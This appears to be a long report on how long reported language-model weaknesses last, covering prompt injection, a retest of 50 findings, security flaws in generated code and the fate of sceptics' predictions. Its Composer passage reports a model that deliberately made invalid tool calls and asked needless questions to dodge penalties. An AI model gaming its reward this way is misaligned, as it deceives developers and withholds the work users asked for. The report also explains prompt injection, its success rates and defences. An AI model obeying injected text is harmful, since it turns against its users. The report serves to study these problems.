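At least one company already updates a commercial model's weights based on how people use it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, which Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026, describes how the software company Cursor trains its programming model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests that the new version is not worse, and can release one as often as every five hours. In a comparative test with real users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent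 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Learning from use gave Composer new faults. Composer calls tools, for example to open a file, and Cursor at first discarded sessions with an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because that avoided a bad score. It also began asking more and more clarifying questions instead of editing code, because it could not be penalized for code it did not write. Cursor changed the scoring in both cases.

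Composer learns general habits from all its users together rather than one customer's procedures, although Cursor says it is exploring versions for particular organisations. Frequent updates also make a buyer's own testing less useful, because the version a buyer approves may be replaced the same day. The Oxford researchers raise the same problem for safety evaluations, which assume that people use the same model the evaluators tested. Frozen weights are therefore partly a safeguard, and some buyers may prefer them.

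### Instructions and documents in one stream

When a user asks an assistant to summarise an email, the product usually joins the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request and the email into one sequence of tokens, which the same network processes. Text in the email can therefore influence the model in the same way as an instruction from the user, even though the user meant the email only as material to read. Security specialists call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection.

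Markers can show the model where each part begins, and post-training can teach it to give the user's words more weight. These measures reduce the chance that the model will follow instructions in a document, but they do not eliminate it.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, a technical director there, compares prompt injection with an older problem. In SQL injection, a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such division, because it only predicts the next token from everything before it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

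Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about its Atlas web browser, in which an AI agent can click and type for the user. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but it expected to keep reducing the risk.

Neither statement is a proof, and a future design might separate instructions from data better. But people would still sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as an installation manual or a manager's email. An agent that ignored all such instructions could not do those jobs, so it would have to judge which ones the user would want it to follow, and it could judge wrongly.

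### How often do attacks still succeed?

Injection attacks succeed much less often than they used to. Willison (2025), VentureBeat and The Decoder report results that Anthropic published for its own products, and *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for a recent model.

| System and date | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
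| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | 123 cases, no added safeguards | 23.6% | Willison |
| Anthropic model operating a graphical interface, February 2026 | One attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| The same model | Up to 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| The same model | Up to 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
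| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | Up to 15 attempts, test by the security firm Gray Swan | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | Instructions in outside content | 2.87%, if the other 97.13% failed | Cross |

The tests differ too much to read the rows as a single trend. But on Gray Swan's test, attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time against the previous model, Opus 4.8, so the rate fell by more than half in one generation. The network design presumably changed little between these models, which suggests that training and safeguards determine much of the rate.

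A low success rate for single attempts can be misleading, because an attacker can try again. In the February results, the success rate rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200. Even with no successes in the 129 browser scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% if those scenarios were a random sample of attacks. But real attackers look for attacks the developer's test left out rather than choosing at random.

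The number of attacks in a vendor's test is weak evidence too. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection may be the same attack repeated, and that training on more attack examples left agents easier to hijack. OpenAI trains a model to search for new kinds of attack, then trains its browser agent to resist the attacks that model finds.

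### Limiting what an agent can do

If some attacks will always succeed, the damage depends on what the agent has permission to do. Anthropic notes that browser agents are exposed because they read text from many sources and can take many actions. A company can restrict which sources an agent reads and which actions it can take.

David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could use any tool the model can use. The main protection should come from ordinary software that enforces fixed rules, because a persuasive message can't change how it applies them. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is reading someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading emails from strangers then couldn't open the payroll system, whatever the emails contained. If a company can't accept the remaining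 risk, he suggests that the task may not suit a language model.

Some vendors build such rules into their products. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft has developed FIDES, a system that controls how information flows through an agent, so that it can block some attacks with certainty instead of relying on the model's judgement. David C is warier of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword a message in endless ways. David C is also wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

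OpenAI similarly advises users of its browser to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, give it narrow tasks, and check the details when it asks them to confirm a purchase or an email. But an employee who approves 60 requests a day may stop reading them.

### What can the product layer cover, and at what price?

| Weakness | How much comes from the design | What has reduced it | What the product can do | Cost |
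|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-directional recall | Little. Similar networks learn both directions if their training requires it | Text in both orders, and other training objectives | Search for the record and put it in the prompt | An accurate, current collection of records |
| Joining two stored facts | Much, when the model answers at once | Written reasoning | Use a reasoning mode | More tokens and slower answers |
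| No learning from use | Little. Developers freeze the weights, partly to avoid forgetting | Research methods, and frequent retraining in at least one product | Search, long prompts and memory | Longer inputs, missed notes, and staff time to remove old ones |
| Instructions mixed with data | Much. The network has no enforced boundary between them | Post-training and safeguards | Limit the agent's access and require approval | An agent that does less, and staff time for approvals |

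A remedy for one of these weaknesses can worsen another. Search and memory make up for one-directional recall and fixed weights by adding text to the model's input, and some of that text may come from outsiders. An assistant that reads only the company's own price list has little exposure to prompt injection. Connecting it to customers' emails lets it keep up with their latest requests but also makes it more exposed to prompt injection. A company that adds such a source should review the assistant's permissions at the same time. It might, for example, let the assistant draft refunds but not pay them.

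## How long do reported weaknesses last?

Leading models mostly stopped miscounting letters within about two years of the "strawberry" exchange, while prompt injection still sometimes works despite years of effort to prevent it. Someone who reads about a new weakness doesn't know which of the two it will resemble. They can use the record of earlier weaknesses to make a starting estimate of how long it will last, as an insurer sets a new driver's premium from the accident records of other drivers.

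### Fifty findings, retested on 20 models

The broadest record comes from Queen and Zou, two researchers at Stanford University. In November 2026 they published a retest of 50 widely cited findings about language models. They repeated each paper's set-up on 20 models from eight developers, all released between July 2024 and September 2026. The models ranged from small to large, and some had openly released weights.

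Queen and Zou express each new result as a fraction of the effect in the original paper. If a paper found a fault in 40% of answers and a newer model shows it in 10%, the fraction is 0.25. They fit a trend line to these fractions by model release date and read off its value for 30 September 2026. They call a finding "expired" if that value is 0.2 or less.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
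| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, failing at arithmetic in unusual number bases, missing facts in the middle of a long text, inventing citations, dropping correct answers when challenged, leaking private details from meeting summaries |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | The reversal curse, failing to join two facts, losing track of instructions over several turns, some social biases, inventing names of software packages, hallucinating in specialised fields, yielding to prompt injection |
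| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly matters of preference and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring their own answers when acting as judges, fitting praise to what the user prefers, producing uneven "random" numbers |

An expired finding doesn't always mean that models have improved. Earlier models preferred research abstracts written by AI to those written by people. The trend line for that preference has passed zero, so newer models tend to prefer the abstracts written by people, which could also be a bias.

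Gubailovsky reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, an article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, that the weaknesses that disappeared did so an average of about 16 months after publication. Models stopped reasoning too long about simple arithmetic within six weeks, while a stereotyped description of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

The 16-month average appears to cover only the findings that had expired. Including the other 28 would raise it, but nobody knows when they will expire. Gubailovsky also reports that about 60% of the weaknesses were still noticeable in new models two years after publication, so a typical reported weakness outlasts a two-year contract. Queen and Zou's own summary, that most findings had failed or substantially weakened within 15 months, sounds more dramatic partly because it includes weaknesses that shrank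 but remained.

The dates are also rough. The study tested no model from before July 2024, so it can't show when a weakness reported in early 2023 began to fade.

### Invented citations

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and looked for every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented citations, though some models still do. In a blog post on the study, Turner (2026) describes the rate for today's leading models as at or near zero.

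But invented citations in published research have become much more common. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 invented citations. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

The two results are compatible. The papers date from 2025 or earlier, before the newest models in the retest were available. Many more people also use AI to write papers now than in 2023. If the error rate falls from 50% to 5% while use grows twentyfold, the total number of errors doubles. The same can happen when a company moves from a small trial to general use, so it should estimate the number of errors it will have to catch as well as the error rate.

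Walters and Wilder's figure also shows that an "expired" weakness can still be considerable. If the effect is simply the share of fake citations, the finding would count as expired once that share fell from 55% to 11%, a fifth of its original level, even though models would still be inventing about one citation in nine. Leading models do much better than that, but a buyer could not learn this from the label "expired".

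### Which weaknesses faded?

Queen and Zou found that the findings that no longer held were mostly about failures of capability, while those that persisted or strengthened mostly concerned preferences and judgement. This is likely because developers can generate as many arithmetic or letter-counting exercises as they need and mark them automatically. No program can mark whether a business plan deserved a model's praise, and the people who rate such answers may favour praise because they enjoy it.

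The counts by topic fit this pattern less well. Five of the nine findings about reasoning expired, but so did six of the eleven about sycophancy and deception. Three of the ten findings about models as judges, reviewers and raters (30%) persisted or strengthened, compared with 22% of all 50 findings. If only two of the ten had done so, the share would have been 20%, slightly below the overall figure.

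Models no longer show one form of sycophancy, dropping a correct answer when challenged, but another form, fitting praise to the user's preference, has grown stronger. A test can check the first behaviour against a known answer, but there is no known answer for how much praise a poem deserves. How easily someone can check the output may therefore be a better guide to whether a weakness will fade than whether the topic sounds like a skill or a preference.

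Picking random numbers is an exception. Anyone can check whether a model picks 7 too often when asked for a number from 1 to 10, yet this weakness grew. Developers may have had little reason to fix it, since a product can call an ordinary random-number generator.

Developers often have one model grade the answers of several. The strengthened finding that these judges prefer their own answers doesn't always indicate bias, because those answers may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and code, where the researchers knew which answers were correct. Much of the self-preference in capable models was justified. But judges still wrongly favoured their own answers, particularly on tasks they had done badly, and stronger models were more prone to this when they were wrong. If a company has a chatbot grade its own drafts, the grades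 will therefore be least reliable for the drafts that most need checking.

### What the retest can miss

Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings. Developers have heard of those too, and they have a reason to fix well-known failures because these are embarrassing. An obscure failure, such as misreading Portuguese customs forms, may last longer. Striking first results also tend to shrink when anyone repeats the experiment, even if the models haven't changed. The study includes checks on whether its set-ups reproduce the original results, which should limit the effect of this shrinkage but can't correct for the choice of well-known failures.

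The trend line shows an average across models, so it doesn't describe any particular product. If nine models have lost a fault and a tenth has it at full strength, the average effect is 0.1, which is well inside the expired range, but a buyer of the tenth model still gets the whole fault. Queen and Zou say that a finding can expire while the effect remains strong in some models. Cheap, small models seem the most likely to keep a fault that others have lost, given how badly some of them did at stating their confidence and counting objects.

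Repeating the original prompts makes the comparison fair, but some of those prompts have been online for years, and newer models may have trained on them. A model can then answer the original prompt correctly and still fail on a similar one. ChatGPT, for example, correctly counted the r's in "strawberry" but miscounted them in "cranberry".

Zou was also involved in an earlier dispute about what a fixed prompt can measure. In 2023, Zou and two colleagues reported that GPT-4's success at recognising prime numbers had dropped from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June (VentureBeat, *Not just in your head ChatGPT's behavior is changing say AI researchers*). Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two Princeton computer scientists, found no evidence that the model had lost any ability. Its responses to certain prompts had changed, and the ability reappeared with slightly different wording. A fault can also stop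 appearing with the old wording but still appear with a new one.

Some weaknesses that no longer appear in the original tests still appear in harder ones. Models now mostly keep a correct answer when a user challenges it the way the original papers did, but in the SPINE benchmark, leading models still often gave in when the user kept arguing. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) reports a similar result for seven models, whose answers could look reliable in a single exchange but become unstable once the user repeated a false claim. The improvement on the original tests may be good enough for a product that answers one question at a time, but it is little evidence of how a model will perform in a tutoring service, where a student may keep arguing.

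### New papers about old models

A weakness may have faded before anyone publishes it. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that compared models with each other or with some standard. It measured the age of the newest model each publication identified, from the model's release to the publication date. The median age more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, then fell modestly in 2026. The paper also cites Kim and colleagues' analysis of 5,343 medical publications, in which the newest model tested had a median age of 14.2 months at publication.

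The Stanford study's times to expiry leave out this delay because Queen and Zou count from publication, when the models a paper tested may already be more than a year old. A buyer who reads a "new" finding should therefore check the model's name and release date before asking how long the weakness will last.

Of the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after that successor's release. Slow peer review is only part of the reason. Among journal articles published after the successor's release, 80.6% had also reached the journal after it. The models tested in preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for review, were 109 days younger than those in journal submissions, after adjustment for the year and the way Gabashvili found the papers. Much of the collection comes from reviews of health research, so the delay may differ in other fields.

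Many software teams switch to a newer model long before a study of their old one appears. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports that in data from Vercel, which hosts web applications, most AI traffic goes to models less than two months old. Vercel's customers probably switch faster than a hospital or an insurer, so a buyer should ask which version its supplier uses.

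An old test's findings may still apply to new models. Gabashvili points out that releasing a successor doesn't invalidate a finding or prove that the successor does better. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) cites a study that found that using AI for therapy may breach ethical standards. The study tested models such as GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku, many of them outdated. If the pattern in the Stanford results holds, such failures of judgement are less likely to have disappeared than arithmetic failures from the same period.

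The problem is often that the conclusion is worded too broadly. Turner discusses a paper from April 2026 which reported that doctoral students consistently outperformed generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions in the life sciences. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The experiment may be sound, and the paper acknowledges this limitation, but a reader who sees only the conclusion will think it is about AI in 2026. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, makes the same criticism of sentences such as "Large language models achieve 68%", which present one result as a fact about a group of models that keeps changing.

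According to the audit, findings about people and institutions may also stay informative for much longer than rankings of models. On that reasoning, the finding that people trust a flattering chatbot more should still be informative after the 11 chatbots that Cheng and colleagues tested have been replaced.

Sometimes nobody can repeat the original test, because the vendor has withdrawn the model. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) lists 83 publications that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, they appeared 322 days before the model's scheduled retirement in October 2026. After that date, a buyer could test a newer model for the same fault, but could not run the old one to measure the change.

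### Security flaws that stay or come back

A single trend line can also hide faults that return. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tracked the security of AI-written code across three successive releases in each of seven model families. Two families were from Google and OpenAI, and the other five had openly released weights. The study covered 32 models, including the smaller, cheaper versions.

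Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 short tasks, for a total of 380,800 programs. Each task involved an operation that matters for security, but the task descriptions did not mention security. The researchers ran every program twice, once to see whether it did its job and once with an input designed to attack it. They compared the share of programs that worked with the share that both worked and withstood the attack.

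Suppose an old model writes 100 programs, of which 60 work and 40 of those are secure. A newer model also writes 100, of which 85 work and 65 of those are secure. The newer model is safer because a smaller share of its working programs is vulnerable. But it still produces 20 working programs that are not secure, the same number as the old model. These are the dangerous ones, because a customer who tests only whether the software works will accept them.

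In every family, the newest release produced more code that was both working and secure than the first release did, but no family closed the gap. The gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro was as wide as the one Cannavale and colleagues had reported for Llama, Meta's family of open models. They had found progress in GPT and Claude but not in Llama, the only open family in their study. In the new study, the gap narrowed significantly in all five open families, so the earlier contrast between open and commercial models did not hold.

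The results for individual flaws differed from the total. Most models still wrote code that allowed log injection, in which an attacker puts line breaks into an input to forge entries in the program's activity log. The newest commercial models also did worse than their predecessors on some memory and integer flaws, such as reading beyond the end of a block of memory or letting a number grow too large for the space reserved for it. The risk of a given flaw also depended on the programming language, and most models wrote vulnerable code most often in C.

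The smaller versions usually wrote less secure code than the flagships, although the difference shrank over successive releases and Gemini 3.7 Flash was an exception. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to rerun their security checks whenever the model changes, and to put secure software components in the prompt, since models tend to use the components they are given. An upgrade clause in a contract can therefore bring back one flaw along with the fix for another.

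### A starting estimate for a new weakness

The shares of 44%, 34%, 16% and 6% combine findings of very different ages. Gubailovsky dates the 50 findings from late 2022 to late 2025, so by September 2026 some were less than a year old and others were nearly four. The figure of 60% remaining after two years is easier to apply to a contract than these shares. If the same proportion of the remaining weaknesses expires each year, the share left after *t* years is 0.6^(*t*/2).

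| Time after publication | Share still noticeable in new models | Share expired |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 88% | 12% |
| 1 year | 77% | 23% |
| 2 years | 60% | 40% |
| 4 years | 36% | 64% |

The steady rate is an assumption, though it fits the rest of the data. If the 50 findings were spread evenly over their three years, their average age in September 2026 was about two and a quarter years. The formula then predicts that 44% would have expired, which is what Queen and Zou found. The four-year row is the least certain, because none of the findings was that old.

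If the 50 findings were a random sample of reported weaknesses, the true share that have expired could reasonably be anywhere from 31% to 58%. For the nine reasoning findings alone, the range would be roughly 21% to 86%. Because these ranges are so wide, a buyer should adjust the estimate only modestly for the type of weakness. The possible adjustments below start from 40% over two years and are rough judgements, not results from the study.

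| The new weakness | Similar findings in the Stanford study | Chance that it largely disappears from new models within two years |
|---|---|---|
| A skill with cheap, checkable answers that many customers need | Letter counting and arithmetic in other bases expired | 55% |
| A weakness connected with the network's design, or one that attackers exploit | The reversal curse and prompt injection weakened | 25–30% |
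| A matter of taste or judgement, especially one that users enjoy | Praise that follows the user's preference strengthened | 15–20% |
| A checkable skill in a small language or a narrow field | Hallucination in specialised fields weakened | 30% |

How well these numbers apply to a reported weakness depends on the age and number of the models tested. If the original report covered only models from several years ago, the weakness may already be gone, and a few trials on a current model will be more informative than any base rate. Reiter (2026), in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, argues that a problem found in every model tested may be generic, while a problem found in only one may be a quirk of that model. A buyer can avoid a quirk immediately by choosing another product.

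An insurer is about to sign a two-year contract for a tool that reads claim forms. According to a new paper, several current models confuse day and month in 10% of handwritten dates. Answers to this task are easy to check and many customers need them, so the insurer might start with a 55% chance that the problem will be fixed during the contract. The tool runs on a vendor's small model, which will probably improve later than the leading ones, so the estimate could drop to 40%. The contract doesn't oblige the vendor to move to a newer model, but the insurer thinks there is a 75% chance that the vendor will. Multiplying 0.40 by 0.75 gives a 30% chance that the insurer's tool will be fixed before the contract ends.

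So the fault will almost certainly be there during the first year, and the insurer should plan on it still being there when the contract ends. Even if the fault expires, a fifth of the original effect would leave 2% of dates wrong, or 200 in every 10,000. Ordinary software that compares each date with the start and end of the customer's policy would catch some of those errors from the first day, whichever model the vendor uses.

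## How well have predictions about AI's limits held up?

The 50 findings that Queen and Zou retested describe what models did badly when tested. Some researchers went further and predicted that language models would never overcome a particular weakness. Several company leaders predicted instead that a weakness would be gone within a couple of years. Enough time has passed to check the best-known predictions of both kinds and most of the reasons behind them.

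### Can a model learn about the world from text alone?

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They defined meaning as the link between words and something outside language, such as an object or a speaker's intention. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people. It learns to imitate one of them in small talk, but it can't help when the other is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks.

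Bender and Koller also ran a small test, in which OpenAI's GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals". They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. This claim was out of date before they presented the paper that July. In May, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI had described GPT-3, a pure language model that, given some worked examples, got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit ones.

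No test score can settle the broader argument, so the argument doesn't help a buyer work out which tasks a product will fail at. If a chatbot now gives good advice about bears, for example, a defender of the argument can reply that people had already written that advice down.

In a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted that no model trained on text, not even a future "GPT-5000", would learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He said everyone knows this but no text explains it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 could easily do this kind of reasoning a year after the interview.

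LeCun's reason was wrong as well as his example. Text may seldom state the rule about tables, but a network can pick up the pattern from the many sentences about trays, trolleys and spilled coffee. In a later debate reported by The Decoder, he accepted that models have superhuman knowledge in text form but held to his broader view that they lack a fundamental understanding of physical reality. If he is right, that could matter much more to someone buying a warehouse robot than to someone buying a chatbot.

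The sceptics with the most detailed record are Gary Marcus, a psychologist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist. For *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), they gave GPT-3 the openings of stories to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer's suit is stained, and GPT-3 had the lawyer decide to wear a bathing suit to court. They argued that such models learn how words relate to other words and nothing about the world, so more data would make them more fluent but not trustworthy.

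The published failures were not typical of GPT-3's answers. Marcus and Davis published the full record of their 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They explained that they had designed the prompts to be difficult and had dropped those that a product based on GPT-3 handled well. Even so, GPT-3 succeeded on 45% of the tests, failed on 45% and gave flawed answers on the rest.

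In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander retested six of the published failures on a newer version of GPT-3, which got four right, one wrong and one arguably right. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, replied that retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but never deterioration. When they reran the whole set of about 80 examples, the success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%. The newer model had also lost some abilities. For example, when asked how many frogs are on a log if six start there, two leave and three join, the 2020 version correctly answered seven, but the 2022 version answered five.

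So the weakness was fading, but much more slowly than Alexander's test suggested. In *Is GPT 3 capable of reasoning*, GPT-3 had no trouble with an earlier set of Marcus's examples that GPT-2 had failed, and Aschenbrenner wrote that GPT-4 had overcome the limits Marcus predicted after GPT-3. Aschenbrenner was arguing for rapid progress, so his summary is generous.

### Do errors compound until long answers are hopeless?

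LeCun has also offered a mathematical argument, which people still cite. Language models are autoregressive, which means that they write each token on the basis of the tokens before it. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes his conclusion that such models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." Suppose each new token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

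P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 0.1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens has a 90.5% chance of being correct. The chance falls to 36.8% at 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, and to 0.005%, or about one in 22,000, at 10,000 tokens. LeCun accepts that training can reduce the error rate, but not that it can eliminate the problem. With an error rate of 0.01%, the chance still falls to 36.8%, only at 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000.

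Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes real systems. The formula assumes that every token has the same error rate, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from an error.

The assumption of a constant error rate is doubtful, because most tokens are easy to get right. If a 1,000-token answer contains 20 decisions that each carry a 1% risk of error, and the rest is routine wording, the answer will be correct 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of the time. Adding more routine wording would not change that. In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman asked LeCun whether a model might correct itself, and LeCun conceded that treating errors as independent is a strong assumption (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*).

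The assumption that errors are unrecoverable fails if a model can notice and correct its mistakes. Miranda suggests treating an answer as either on track or off track. At each token, an answer that is on track goes wrong with probability *e*, and one that is off track recovers with probability *r*. In the long run, as many answers recover as go wrong at each token, so the share on track settles at *r*/(*e* + *r*) instead of falling to zero. The table uses an error rate *e* of 0.1%.

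| Length in tokens | On track, no recovery | On track, 0.1% chance of recovery per token | On track, 1% chance of recovery per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 90.9% | 93.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 56.8% | 90.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 50.0% | 90.9% |

If the model has a 1% chance per token of catching a mistake, it catches it after about 100 tokens on average, or roughly a paragraph. That is enough to keep a very long piece of work on track nine times out of ten. Similarly, few people could write a long report without mistakes, but most reread their work to catch them.

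LeCun concluded that solving the problem would require models that are not autoregressive, meaning models that don't generate text one piece at a time, with each piece based on those before it. Changing how models are trained can also help, because a model trained only on correct behaviour gets no practice in recovering from mistakes. Reasoning models get some of that practice because they train on their own attempts, including mistakes that they later correct.

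Miranda proposes measuring which formula fits real systems but reports no results. Other evidence counts against the simple version. The research group METR measures the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task takes a person. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that this length reached three hours in April 2026. If a three-hour task takes 50,000 tokens, LeCun's formula gives 80% success only if fatal errors occur about once every 220,000 tokens. Models must either rarely make errors or recover from most of them, and either way they can complete long tasks.

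*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) provides a more direct test. It used a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system treated each move as a separate question and asked the model repeatedly until one answer was far enough ahead of the others. It completed every move correctly. A simpler method, a majority vote among three answers, shows why this works. If each answer is wrong 0.1% of the time, at least two of three are wrong only about 0.0003% of the time, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error rises from 37% to 99.7%.

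Voting works only if the three answers go wrong independently, so it can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. The researchers also gave the model a method for choosing each move, and few business tasks come with such a method.

The original formula still applies to actions that can't be undone. If an AI agent makes 40 payments and each has a 1% chance of going to the wrong account, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, even if the agent later spots its mistakes. Checking each payment before it is sent helps far more than reviewing them at the end of the day.

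### Multiplication, planning and puzzles

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested whether transformers could combine simple steps into long calculations. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and almost always failed with four-digit numbers. When they trained GPT-3 on a huge number of examples, it did well on problems like those in training but failed on larger ones. They concluded that transformers match fragments of calculations they have seen instead of learning a general procedure. They also argued, much as LeCun did, that performance "can rapidly decay with increased task complexity".

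The results were sound for the models tested, but later models did much better. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, found that o1 multiplied numbers of up to nine digits reasonably well, while GPT-4o struggled beyond four. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) used gradual training to teach even an old model, the smallest version of GPT-2, to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing out any steps. Bai and colleagues later studied the same training method on four-digit numbers.

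Subbarao Kambhampati, a specialist in automated planning at Arizona State University, and his colleagues argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". They reasoned that a model does the same amount of computing per token however hard the problem is, so it can only retrieve something that resembles a plan.

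His group tests this with Blocksworld, in which the model must rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. GPT-4 solved about 35% of the problems and fewer than 1% of those in a "mystery" version, which is logically identical but replaces the names of the actions with unrelated words. Seven months after the "can't plan" paper, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that a preview of o1 solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the mystery ones. On problems that needed at least 20 moves, its success rate fell to about 24%.

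A year later the gap had narrowed further. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared three models with LAMA, a conventional planning program, on tasks from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many tasks as LAMA. Every model still solved fewer tasks when the names in them were disguised, but the drop was smaller than for earlier models.

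The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) followed a similar course, but faster. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi, and made each gradually harder. They reported a "complete accuracy collapse beyond certain complexities". Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

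Replies appeared within weeks. The best known, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), pointed out that Apple had marked models as failing some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. It also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions exceeded the models' output limits, and that models could write a program to print the moves. Alex Lawsen, who listed an AI model as his co-author, later described the paper as a joke that contained errors.

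*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues in Spain, was more careful. The researchers repeated the experiments and found that models could handle river crossings with more than 100 pairs of passengers when the puzzles were solvable. But the models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when allowed to work in stages, so output length could not fully explain the problem. Apple had therefore found a real weakness on the Tower of Hanoi, while the apparent weakness on river crossings came from its own test. That November, the voting system of Meyerson and colleagues overcame the Tower of Hanoi weakness.

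### What happened when the test kept changing?

François Chollet, then at Google, worded his prediction more carefully than most sceptics. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) introduced ARC, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet designed each puzzle to need a new rule, so that memorising old ones would not help. He wrote that ARC "does not appear to be approachable by any existing machine learning technique".

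The word "existing" limited that claim to what was available in 2019, and it held for about five years. GPT-3 scored 0% on the test in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". He also predicted, correctly, that o3 might score under 30% on the next version of the test. The released o3 scored about 3% on that version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025.

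By February 2026, however, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached about 85% on ARC-AGI-2. The next month Chollet's organisation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. Leading models scored below 1% at launch. Scores on the earlier versions also started close to zero, so a launch score is poor evidence about the models on sale nine months later.

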